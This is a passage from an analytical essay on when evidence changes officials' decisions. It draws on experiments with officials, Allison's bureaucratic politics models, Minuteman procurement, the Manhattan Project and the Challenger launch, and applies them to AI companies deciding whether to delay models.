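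Participants distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results. They also changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. These biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs would. The range they were 95% sure contained the true effect would be 31% too narrow. Vivalt and Coville found no significant differences in bias between officials, aid workers and researchers. However, the officials started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

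The Brazilian officials did not favour good news, unlike Vivalt and Coville's participants, but both groups paid too little attention to precision. In the Brazilian experiment, the Colombian trial was about 11 times as large as the Jamaican one, so under simple assumptions it should have counted about 11 times as heavily against an official's earlier belief. It counted only 1.8 times as heavily. Showing officials sample sizes instead of confidence intervals is a partial remedy, because it led Vivalt and Coville's participants to take more account of precision.

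Officials make larger mistakes when the evidence bears on a political dispute. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) surveyed 954 of Denmark's 2,445 city councillors. The councillors first gave their views on whether private companies should provide public services, which they often argue about. Some then saw fictitious figures for two schools, one with 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied parents and the other with 107 satisfied and 32 dissatisfied. The first school did better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77%, but a hasty reader might choose the second because it had more satisfied parents. Other councillors saw similar figures about road maintenance.

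When the labels did not reveal which supplier was public and which was private, 73% to 77% of councillors chose correctly, whatever their politics. When the labels did, 84% to 98% of councillors whose views suited the right answer chose it, compared with only 38% to 61% of those whose views clashed with it most strongly. Revealing the type of supplier significantly increased the influence of politics in three of the four comparisons.

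Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce this bias. They gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures about patients' recovery after injuries, all favouring the same provider by about the same margin. When the private provider did better, extra rows widened the gap in accuracy between the two political sides. Their regression implies that councillors most in favour of private provision improved from 77% correct with one row to 92% with five, while those most in favour of public provision fell from 50% to 42%. About two thirds of the increase in the gap therefore came from councillors who favoured private provision reading the longer table more accurately. When the public provider did better, extra rows made no significant difference.

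The councillors knew the data were invented and had nothing to gain from a correct answer, so some may have answered out of loyalty or without doing the arithmetic. They might take more care with a real contract. However, this kind of bias may still be hard to fix, since *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* reports that politicians resisted attempts to reduce it more than the general public did.

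Dahlmann and Petersen, two of Baekgaard's co-authors, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few Danish politicians could deny clear evidence for long and keep the credibility they need to win elections. If so, the evidence would work partly by convincing voters, who would then change the politicians' incentives.

### From tax letters to AI

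The reminder letter was a very easy case for getting officials to act on evidence. It was cheap and politically uncontroversial, a mayor could order it without anyone's agreement, and it worked whether or not the neighbouring town sent one. Hjort and colleagues warn that changing officials' beliefs may have less effect on policies that are expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive.

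Some decisions about AI are like a city's decision to reword a letter it already sends. A company that already tests its models before release could add a test after learning that it catches a dangerous fault, and an agency that collects reports of AI accidents could add a question to its form. One manager may be able to make either change at little cost, so better evidence could be enough to prompt it.

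A new reporting rule is harder, even if nobody objects to it. Someone has to design the forms, find staff to read them and keep the system running after its first supporters leave. The American cities often failed to do this even for a single letter that they knew worked. Getting a senior official to take responsibility for such a rule may therefore achieve more than commissioning another study.

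AI tools might help with this obstacle, but perhaps more by doing the work than by giving advice. City staff rated practical support and extra staff time as more helpful than stronger evidence, and an AI assistant that drafted the letters and ran the mailing would provide some of that support. Researchers could test whether AI-generated advice changes decisions by giving it to randomly chosen officials and, as Hjort and colleagues did, checking a year or two later what they had done. Asking officials whether they liked the advice would not be enough. In one study that DellaVigna and colleagues list, researchers trained 301 Pakistani deputy ministers in AI and measured their support for using it in policy, which is an opinion, not a decision.

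A decision to delay a flagship model has almost none of the features that made the reminder letter easy to adopt. It could cost a company a large part of its expected revenue, its directors and investors might have to agree, and the benefit would depend on what rivals did. The evidence would also be worse, because researchers had tested reminder letters in randomised trials in several countries, but nobody can run such trials of an AI catastrophe. Officials would have to judge uncertain forecasts, and Vivalt and Coville's results suggest they would do this badly. If slowing AI down became a partisan issue, many politicians might also misread evidence that favoured the other side.

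We therefore can't use the 10-point effect from Brazil to estimate how often better evidence would lead a company to delay a model or a government to require a delay. But the experiments don't show that evidence would fail to change those decisions, because no official in them had to choose whether to give up anything as valuable as what a company or government would give up by delaying a model.

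## Bureaucratic politics: decisions explained by office and career

A mayor can decide alone to send a reminder letter, but larger decisions need the agreement of many people, who may want different things even when they accept the same facts. Political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how much these differences matter. Their main example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the US government discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explains the blockade in three ways, and information plays a different part in each. Allison developed these explanations further in a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*.

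### Three explanations of one blockade

The rational actor model treats a government as one person who compares the options and picks the best. Kennedy's advisers considered options including diplomacy, an invasion and an air strike on the missile sites. A blockade showed resolve without an attack, and it left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether to risk a clash at sea. In this model, better analysis changes the decision whenever it changes which option looks best. The companies and states in the race models decide this way.

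The organisational process model treats a government as a loose alliance of large organisations that follow routines. These routines determine what leaders learn, when they learn it and which options they have. An American agent saw part of a missile in Cuba on 12 September, but such reports usually took 9 to 12 days to reach Washington. On 4 October, a committee ordered a spy plane to fly over western Cuba. The successful flight came ten days later, partly because the Air Force and the CIA both wanted to run it.

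Routines also shaped the plans for an air strike. Kennedy's advisers wanted to hit only the missile sites, but Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba. Their manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed they would have to bomb a wide area. In the second week, a closer look showed that moving a missile took six days, and the limited strike became an option again. In this model, better analysis helps only if it reaches the people who need it through some routine, so a reformer would do more by changing who reports to whom, or which plans staff prepare in advance, than by commissioning another study.

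The bureaucratic politics model explains a government's decision as the outcome of bargaining among officials whose offices and careers give them different stakes. Everyone around Kennedy saw the same photographs of the missiles in Cuba. Kennedy had publicly promised to act if offensive missiles appeared there, and congressional elections were weeks away, so he could not ignore the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued at first that they barely changed the military balance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, saw a chance to get rid of Fidel Castro. Kennedy initially preferred an air strike, but McNamara, Robert Kennedy (the president's brother and attorney general) and the presidential aide Theodore Sorensen formed a coalition for the blockade.

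Better analysis matters in this model if it changes the mind of someone with power or gives one side an argument that persuades the others. The argument doesn't have to be true. The coalition's strongest argument was that an air strike could not be limited to the missiles. Allison says this was wrong, and he lists the error among several factors that prevented the strike, any of which might have been essential. If he is right, a more accurate briefing could have led Kennedy to choose the more dangerous option.

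Officials' stakes can also stop information from reaching the leader. John McCone, the head of the CIA, told Kennedy in August that he suspected the Soviet Union of preparing to send missiles, and Kennedy dismissed this as the suspicion of a hawk. McCone repeated the warning in telegrams from his honeymoon, but his deputy, who knew Kennedy had dismissed it, was reluctant to pass them on outside the agency. Kennedy therefore lacked information in September partly because of an incentive that affected his subordinates.

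### Analysis as a weapon

In a 1972 article, Allison and Morton Halperin, a Pentagon official in the 1960s, argued that senior officials care most about the health of their own organisation, which depends on its influence, missions and capabilities (quoted in Clayton, *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*). Halperin's book *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) describes how officials use analysis against one another. They report the facts that support their position, commission studies from people likely to reach the conclusion they want, and keep anyone with awkward facts away from the president.

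Allison explains that in this setting, an official who admits to doubts loses to colleagues who sound sure, so someone who thinks one option is only slightly better has to argue as if it were obviously better. Similarly, if a forecast put the chance of disaster at 15%, one side would present it as proof of danger and the other as proof of safety.

Better forecasting tools could give each side more support for the position it already holds, since an official can keep asking until she gets an answer she likes. Picking answers this way is harder if all sides agree on the questions beforehand and everyone sees the answers. The rules for using a tool may therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

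### How well office predicts opinion

The best-known summary of the bureaucratic politics model is the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit." Allison's example is a dispute over the B-36 bomber, which the Air Force wanted and the Navy saw as a rival to its own plans. An admiral testified that the bomber was a bad gamble with national security, while the Air Force secretary claimed it could destroy targets that might take armies years to reach.

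Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that senior officials often don't take the positions their offices would predict. McNamara ran the Defense Department but argued for restraint during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy's office gave him no particular role in the crisis, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who joined the discussions, held no office. In 1966 and 1967, the defense secretary favoured diplomacy in Vietnam, while the secretary of state defended the military.

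Krasner's larger objection is that the president has power over the other players. He appoints the most important officials, decides whose advice he hears and can dismiss anyone who disagrees too often. During the missile crisis, Kennedy overruled his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft missile base after it shot down an American plane. Krasner accepts that officials sometimes make policy on their own, but he thinks this happens when the president isn't paying attention, and that the president chooses what to pay attention to. Krasner also worries that the model gives leaders an excuse, because voters can't sensibly punish a president for what the bureaucracy did.

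Allison partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that personality and earlier commitments also shape an official's views, and that office predicts them most reliably in matters such as budgets and procurement. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the model much harder to test, because any view an official expresses can be attributed to her office, her personality or her earlier commitments.

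Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The rational actor model has a similar weakness to the bureaucratic one, since, as Allison admitted, an imaginative analyst can always find some goal that makes a government's action look sensible. Organisations that follow routines also don't necessarily behave crudely. A chess program follows fixed rules and can still respond to almost any position. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book left some of these conceptual problems unsolved.

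*Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes, 1994) tested the bureaucratic politics model on a subject where it should have done well, the make-up of the US Navy's forces. Naval officers build their careers in rival branches, such as aviation, submarines and surface ships, each with its own expensive equipment. If careers drive decisions, the Navy should spend more on aircraft when its chief is a former pilot and more on submarines when he is a former submariner. Rhodes found that the chief's branch did not predict how the Navy divided its budget.

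This is stronger evidence than another reading of the Cuban crisis, because the model's prediction could be proved wrong, and it was. But the test concerns the branch a chief came from. A submariner who becomes chief is responsible for the whole Navy, and if he stops favouring submarines, his new office may be the reason. He also serves for only a few years, while ships take years to build, and the defense secretary and Congress have a say in what the Navy buys. The result is therefore stronger evidence against lasting loyalty to a branch than against the influence of a person's current job.

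### How many Minuteman missiles?

In the missile race of the early 1960s, the United States kept building even after officials learned that the Soviet Union was behind. Early in 1961, according to Time's *Defense*, McNamara caused an uproar by remarking that the Russians probably had no more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs later that year confirmed that they had few.

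In September, McNamara drafted advice to Kennedy on how many missiles and bombers to buy (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). He estimated that the Soviets had 25 to 50 launchers. Even 25 was well above the four missiles that Emery-Xu and colleagues give for 1961. McNamara expected the Soviets to have 200 to 400 missiles by mid-1964, while the Air Force's estimate for 1964 was about 850.

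The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in fixed underground silos by mid-1967 and another 300 on mobile launchers. McNamara recommended 900 in silos and 100 on mobile launchers. The table shows what each party wanted to buy in the next budget. Minuteman was an Air Force missile, and Polaris was a Navy missile launched from submarines.

| Who | Fixed Minuteman | Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 600 | 0 |
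| Navy | At most 100 | 160 |
| Army | At most 100 | 96 |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | At most 300 | 96 |
| Joint Chiefs as a group | 300 | 128 |
| McNamara | 100 | 96 |

Each service with a missile wanted more of it than anyone else did, as the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" would predict. The Joint Chiefs' figure for Polaris looks like a compromise, since it is halfway between the Navy's 160 and the 96 that the Army and the chairman wanted. The Army's numbers match McNamara's, perhaps because it had no missile to promote, or because it hoped to spend the money on soldiers.

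McNamara gave three main reasons for his own figure. First, he wanted the United States to be able to strike Soviet bases after a Soviet attack and still hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet cities. A smaller force could only retaliate against cities. A force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike was almost certainly impossible to build, and trying might provoke an arms race.

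McNamara's second reason was diminishing returns. The services' combined proposals would cost about $10 billion more than his over five years. In his middle scenario for 1967, either force would destroy 79% of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities, but the larger force would destroy 25% of hardened missile sites instead of 7%. He thought this gain was not worth the money. Time reported that supporters of the Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet weapons. They could have accepted all his calculations and still asked for more missiles, because they disagreed with him about the goal.

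Finally, McNamara argued that the United States could wait to order more missiles. Nobody could know how many missiles the Soviet Union would have, because its leaders might not have decided yet and would react to what the Americans did. He therefore planned to expand production capacity to more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month. He was confident that if the Soviet Union built faster than expected, he would find out in time, and new missiles would be ready about 26 months after an order.

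These reasons support a rival to the bureaucratic explanation, namely that uncertainty about future Soviet forces justified the number. McNamara's planners had to allow for anywhere from 400 to 1,100 hardened Soviet missile sites in 1967, so a force of 1,000 was not obviously excessive. Most of the 1,000 missiles were also only planned. McNamara asked for 150 Minuteman missiles in the next budget, including 50 mobile ones, while the Air Force wanted 650.

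However, uncertainty is a better argument for the spare factory capacity than for the missiles. The United States already planned to have 600 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964. Including older types, it would have about 850 intercontinental missiles, enough to match even the Air Force's estimate of the Soviet force and at least twice as many as McNamara expected the Soviets to have. If he could detect a Soviet build-up in time, he didn't need many more as insurance. The case for the rest depends on his other aim, striking Soviet bases after an attack.

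The memorandum also contains some direct evidence of bargaining. On 11 September, the chiefs told McNamara that they were worried about retiring the old B-47 bombers, and he responded by keeping five more wings of them for two years. He compared his missile force with the services' larger one, but published no such calculation for a smaller one. The argument about diminishing returns might also have ruled out some of his own 900 missiles. He was writing to persuade a president whose generals disagreed with him, so his stated reasons may not have been his only ones.

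Routine had a large influence too. About 78% of the money McNamara requested for these forces in the next budget year was to carry out decisions made in earlier years, before he had the new estimates. Cancelling missiles the Air Force had already ordered would have been a different kind of decision from declining to order more.

The best explanation combines all of these factors. The services' offices explain their requests very well but McNamara's figure less well, since he refused more than 60% of the Minuteman missiles the Air Force wanted. This favours Krasner, particularly as Kennedy had told McNamara to run the Pentagon from the top down and, according to Time, the chiefs had lost much of their influence over the size of the nuclear force. The new information probably helped McNamara resist the Air Force, but it did not change the Air Force's request or reduce the 600 missiles already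 on the way. The United States eventually stopped at 1,000 fixed Minuteman missiles.

### Inside an AI company

People in an AI company also have different stakes. Investors want their shares to gain value, and board members answer for the company as a whole. Product teams earn promotions for launches, while safety staff are employed to find problems. When they read the same worrying test result, a product manager may ask whether she will miss her launch date, a safety researcher whether there is time to repeat the test, and an investor whether the news will affect the next round of funding.

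A company can then take a risk that is bad for it even though everyone involved knows the facts. In the invented example of a company without rivals, the company should delay when the chance of disaster is above about 3.6%. Suppose that the decision actually belongs to a product manager. She gains 1 if she launches safely, gains nothing if she delays, and loses 5 if there is a disaster. If the chance of disaster is p, launching is worth this much to her:

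1 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 1 − 6p

She launches unless the chance is above about 16.7%. If a better forecast raises her estimate from 1% to 10%, she still launches, even though the company would want to delay. An outsider who treated the company as a single actor would wrongly conclude that it had not understood the danger.

The bureaucratic view therefore predicts that changing who decides can change the decision, even if nobody learns anything new and the company's payoffs stay the same. For example, requiring a safety team's approval for every launch should prevent some launches that would go ahead if the team had the same evidence but could only advise. In a single-actor view, moving the authority would make no difference.

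The bureaucratic politics model also predicts compromises that no analysis recommended. If the safety team wants eight weeks of testing and the product team wants two, they may settle on five, just as the Joint Chiefs settled on 128 Polaris missiles. The model also predicts that people's estimates of the danger will vary with their jobs, even when they have seen the same test results. But as with the bankers, people may have chosen jobs that suit their beliefs.

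If office and career explain decisions, policy should change more often after a change of personnel than after new evidence. Allison observed that officials who have tied their careers to a war rarely decide that it is no longer worth fighting, and he predicted that North Vietnam would surrender only after a change in who held power. North Vietnam won, so his prediction went untested. By the same reasoning, executives at an AI company who rose by shipping products quickly will seldom be the ones to slow down, whatever the safety team reports.

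Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, argued that government agencies set up to promote an idea face a trade-off between surviving and spreading it. An agency insulated from the rest of the government is more likely to survive but has less influence over it. A company's safety team might face a similar trade-off. A separate safety department might keep its independence and publish good research that product teams ignore. Safety researchers inside product teams could influence more launches, but managers could reassign them more easily.

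Krasner's objection is at least as strong for companies as for governments. A founder who hires the senior staff and controls most of the votes can end an internal dispute whenever she likes, so her own beliefs and incentives may explain the release of a flagship model better than bargaining does. Bargaining should matter more in the many decisions she never reviews, such as which faults to fix first or how long to run a test. If investors or directors can remove her, as OpenAI's board removed its chief executive for a few days in 2023, she has to bargain over the large decisions too. An adviser with a better forecast would therefore need to know who controls the decision and what that person would lose by acting on the forecast.

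## Two historical cases: the Manhattan Project and the Challenger launch

In the invented example, a company that races only because it thinks a rival is close behind will wait once it learns that the rival is years away. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had feared a German bomb. In late 1944 they learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but they carried on. In January 1986, the US space agency, NASA, launched the space shuttle Challenger the morning after engineers had warned against it, and the official inquiry concluded that the people in charge had not known enough. The Manhattan Project seems to support the incentive view and Challenger the information view, though the details make both cases less clear.

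### A race without a rival

The United States started the project because it feared a German bomb. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as his own. He was right about that, but at about the same time Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and kept only a modest research programme. Compton's fears seem to have been genuine, though they also supported his case for speeding up his own work.

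The evidence against a German bomb built up slowly:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but he refused to treat this as final while any doubt remained.
- In February 1944, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
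- In November 1944, the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies, reached Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers there that, according to HistoryNet, included correspondence with Germany's leading nuclear scientist, Werner Heisenberg.

Goudsmit later called these papers irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, and pointed out that they were found eight months before the first American test (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). He was less certain at the time and wanted to investigate further. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the spring of 1945, when the Allies captured the remaining German scientists and equipment.

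The scientists heard the news at different times. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, the historian Martin Sherwin says that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, heard about the Alsos findings much later. But Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked there, remembered hearing in October 1944, before Alsos reached Strasbourg, that Germany was not working on a bomb. James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists on the project, had told him. Sherwin was surprised, but Rotblat's account is plausible because British intelligence had reached the same conclusion a year earlier.

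Rotblat had joined the project only so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes how he had already begun to doubt the project's purpose. The American effort was so large that he did not believe Germany could match it, and in March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. After Chadwick's news, he asked to leave.

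Security officers responded by compiling a file in which they accused Rotblat of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that the details were false, and the head of security conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. The scientists who stayed tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

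### Why the work went on

The most convincing explanation for the leaders' decision is that they had another use for the bomb. In June 1943, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they meant to use the bomb on Japan rather than Germany. At least some leaders had thought about Japan well before Alsos reached Strasbourg, and Japan was still fighting when they learned that Germany had no bomb. For anyone who wanted a weapon against Japan, that news had no value because it could not change their choice. Groves's remark about the Soviet Union suggests another purpose, but the evidence for it is one man's memory, written down four decades later.

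Momentum also kept people working. Colleagues who stayed most often told Rotblat that they were curious whether their calculations were right, and they put off the debate about using the bomb until after the test. It is harder to show that momentum drove the leaders. By late 1944 the government had already spent heavily on the plants that made the bomb's fuel, so finishing the project cost much less than starting it had. A planner who ignored the money already spent might still have chosen to finish.

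Rotblat recalled that some scientists thought the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer a threat, but feared that saying so would damage their careers. These scientists had an incentive to stay quiet, and the accusation against Rotblat suggests that their fear was reasonable. He doesn't say how many there were, and he thought that most scientists had no moral objection and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

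Ignorance only partly explains why the scientists kept working. Many may not have known during the winter that Germany had no bomb, but everyone knew when Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the work continued for the ten weeks until the test. If a lack of information had been the main reason most of them stayed, the surrender should have led many to leave. But by then they were close to the result they were curious about, and the argument that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan still applied.

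Albert Einstein, by contrast, clearly attributed his role in starting the project to a lack of information. In 1939 he signed a letter to Roosevelt that warned of a possible German bomb and encouraged American research. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. However, he said this after Hiroshima, when he had reason to regret the letter. Nobody could have known in 1939 that the Germans would fail, because Germany had not yet decided how hard to try. Einstein also had no say in whether the project continued, since the Army considered him a security risk and he never worked on it. His remark is therefore evidence of his own reason for helping to start the project, but not of the leaders' reasons for finishing it.

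The same fact could have mattered far more in 1942 than it did in 1944. If Compton and his colleagues had known that Germany was giving up, they would have lost their most urgent argument for building production plants. Two years later, the plants and the plans for Japan gave the leaders reasons to continue that did not depend on Germany. Similarly, an AI company that says it is racing only to stop a less careful rival could learn that the rival is far behind only after it has customers and investors who may want the product for other reasons.

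### The night before the launch

The space shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, which the company Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup. If both failed, hot gas could escape and destroy the shuttle. Cold makes the rubber harder, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, said that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

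On a flight in January 1985, gas blew past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol estimated that the rings were at 53°F (12°C) at the time. The forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 was 26°F to 29°F, a few degrees below freezing, so Thiokol's engineers asked for a discussion with NASA the evening before.

Thiokol's engineers faxed their charts to NASA and presented them by telephone. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) later took testimony from the people on the call.

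Managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, attacked the reasoning. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the problem. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. When asked to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying since October to get data on how cold affects the rubber. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that a 53°F limit might prevent NASA from launching until April.

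Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. The managers discussed tests in which a ring had sealed even with large pieces cut out of it. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

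Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning. All seven people on board died.

### Whether the managers knowingly gambled

The Rogers Commission found that the officials with final authority did not know about the engineers' recommendation or their continuing opposition. It concluded that if they had known all the facts, it was "highly unlikely that they would have decided to launch". Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two officials at the top of the launch chain, heard nothing about the argument. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich at about 11:30 that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument because he thought the matter was already settled at his own level. William Lucas, Marshall's director, knew that Thiokol had raised a concern but heard the next morning that everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had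 known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch.

The Commission blamed more than poor communication. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), it described "unrelenting pressure" to launch more often while NASA downgraded its safety work. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Many people took this to mean that the managers had understood the danger and taken the risk anyway.

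The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research with the same suspicion. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", but the original documents contradicted this. She published her study in 1996, and her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarises its main finding, which she calls the normalisation of deviance.

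When a booster came back damaged, the engineers and managers who worked on it first treated the damage as a new danger. They analysed it, found what looked like a local cause, fixed that, and concluded that the joint could tolerate this much damage. Most flights had no damage, and the next flight was often fine, so they saw no clear pattern. Over several years they accepted more and more damage, and each increase seemed reasonable because it was small. Senior officials had to rely on this group's analysis because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they could not study each one.

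Schedule pressure still matters in Vaughan's account, but it affected what people saw as reasonable before they consciously weighed anything. The group did not fully understand why the joints worked as they did, and concern about cost and delay discouraged it from stopping flights long enough to find out. An incentive therefore reduced the information available to everyone, including the people under pressure. This differs from motivated belief because people could reach the reassuring conclusion by following the usual procedures, without wanting it to be true.

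NASA had postponed the launch on 27 January because of strong crosswinds, which supports Vaughan's account. Its managers were willing to lose a day when conditions exceeded a recognised limit, so it is less likely that they knowingly risked seven lives to avoid losing another. Vaughan also relied on more than 200,000 documents collected by the Commission, many written before the accident, so her account depends less than the Commission's on what people said when they faced blame.

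But documents can mislead too. NASA could launch only after the group had certified each part as an acceptable risk, so the joints would have been listed as acceptable whether or not everyone believed it. Vaughan and the Commission also agree more than their reputations suggest. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol had come to accept the seal problems as unavoidable. Vaughan and the Commission disagree most sharply about rules. Vaughan found that the managers followed NASA's procedures when they did not report the argument to Aldrich and Moore, so the warning could fail to reach the two men without anyone hiding it.

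Lund's testimony suggests a further cause. NASA normally expected a contractor to prove that a flight was safe, but that evening Lund felt he had to prove that it was not. The engineers' weak evidence of a serious danger would have been enough to stop the launch under the usual rule, but it could not prove that the flight was unsafe. Reminding both sides of the usual rule might have stopped the launch without new data or any change in what people stood to gain.

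### The flights missing from the charts

Better analysis might also have strengthened the engineers' case. NASA officials told the Commission that the data "didn't hold together", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the engineers' charts. None of the 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for every flight, including those without damage. Tufte argued that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing such a plot.

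All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer flights. Leaving out the undamaged flights hides this pattern and makes temperature look unimportant, because the damaged flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F. Vaughan reports that two investigators for the Commission, neither of them an engineer, found the pattern after the disaster.

Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, defend the engineers. They argue that the engineers did not know the temperatures of all the earlier flights, although they had tried to get them. Tufte's plot also combines different kinds of damage, while the engineers were worried specifically about gas blowing past the rings. It also mixes ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can differ a lot. In January 1985, for example, the rings were at 53°F when the air was at 64°F.

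Vaughan and the engineers disagree about whether the data were available. She believes the group had them but did not think to combine them, because people facing uncertainty tend to fall back on their usual methods. If so, a colleague or a modern AI assistant could have helped within minutes by asking about the undamaged flights. But if the engineers are right that the data were unavailable, someone needed to have given them the temperatures well before that evening.

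Even a better chart might not have settled the argument. It would have answered the objection that temperature made no difference. But every earlier flight had survived, so the chart could show only that cold made damage more likely, and NASA's managers had accepted damage for years because they trusted the second ring. The engineers also feared that cold would stop the second ring from sealing in time, but nobody had run the tests needed to show this. Still, Hardy had said he would not overrule Thiokol, so the chart had to persuade only Lund and his colleagues to keep to their first recommendation.

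### Comparing the two decisions

| Question | Manhattan Project, late 1944 | Challenger, January 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew? | Groves, other leaders and a few scientists knew that a German bomb was very unlikely | Engineers and middle managers had heard the case against launching, but Moore and Aldrich had not |
| Who could stop? | The president and his senior officials; a scientist could only leave | Thiokol's managers, by keeping to their recommendation, or NASA's managers above them |
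| What would stopping have cost? | A possible weapon against Japan, and for some scientists their careers | A delay of a day or more, or months if 53°F became a fixed limit |

At Los Alamos, the scientists knew less than their leaders. Telling them more might have led a few others to follow Rotblat, but it would not have changed what the leaders wanted. At NASA, the people at the top knew less than the engineers and would have lost little by postponing the launch. The Commission's claim about what better-informed officials would have done is therefore believable, even though it relies partly on the word of officials who had reason to make it.

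The managers' incentive to avoid a delay depended on whether they thought they were deciding about one launch or about many. Hardy argued, in a remark quoted by Robison and colleagues, that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. His argument is persuasive for a single launch, but Mulloy was worried about a new temperature limit that could ground the shuttle for much of the winter. That gave NASA a much stronger reason to question the evidence. An AI company might similarly accept a week's delay for one model but resist a safety rule that would also delay every later model.

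We can't tell from two cases how often information changes risky decisions. People remember these two because one ended with atomic bombs and the other with seven deaths on live television, and both outcomes influenced what witnesses later said. Rotblat wrote his account after four decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons. NASA's managers testified when they might lose their jobs, and the engineers testified after it was clear they had been right. A fairer sample would include launches NASA postponed after someone raised a doubt, and weapons programmes governments abandoned when the threat turned out to be false.

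## What AI leaders say and write about their own constraints

Rotblat and NASA's managers explained their decisions afterwards, when they had reputations to protect, whereas the heads of AI companies explain theirs while still making them, with investors, regulators and rivals listening. How much we can learn from what these leaders say depends partly on how much a false statement would harm them.

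Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive is equally likely to be sincerely worried about safety or pretending to be. If 90% of sincere executives and 80% of pretenders would tell a reporter they are worried, hearing her say so raises the chance that she is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If 30% of sincere executives but only 5% of pretenders would postpone a profitable share sale, seeing her postpone one instead would raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

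AI leaders risk little by making most public statements, but a written policy is riskier because employees and critics can hold the company to it. Private messages that come out in court are often the most revealing, because their writers were not addressing the public, though they may have wanted something from the recipient.

### The emails of OpenAI's founders

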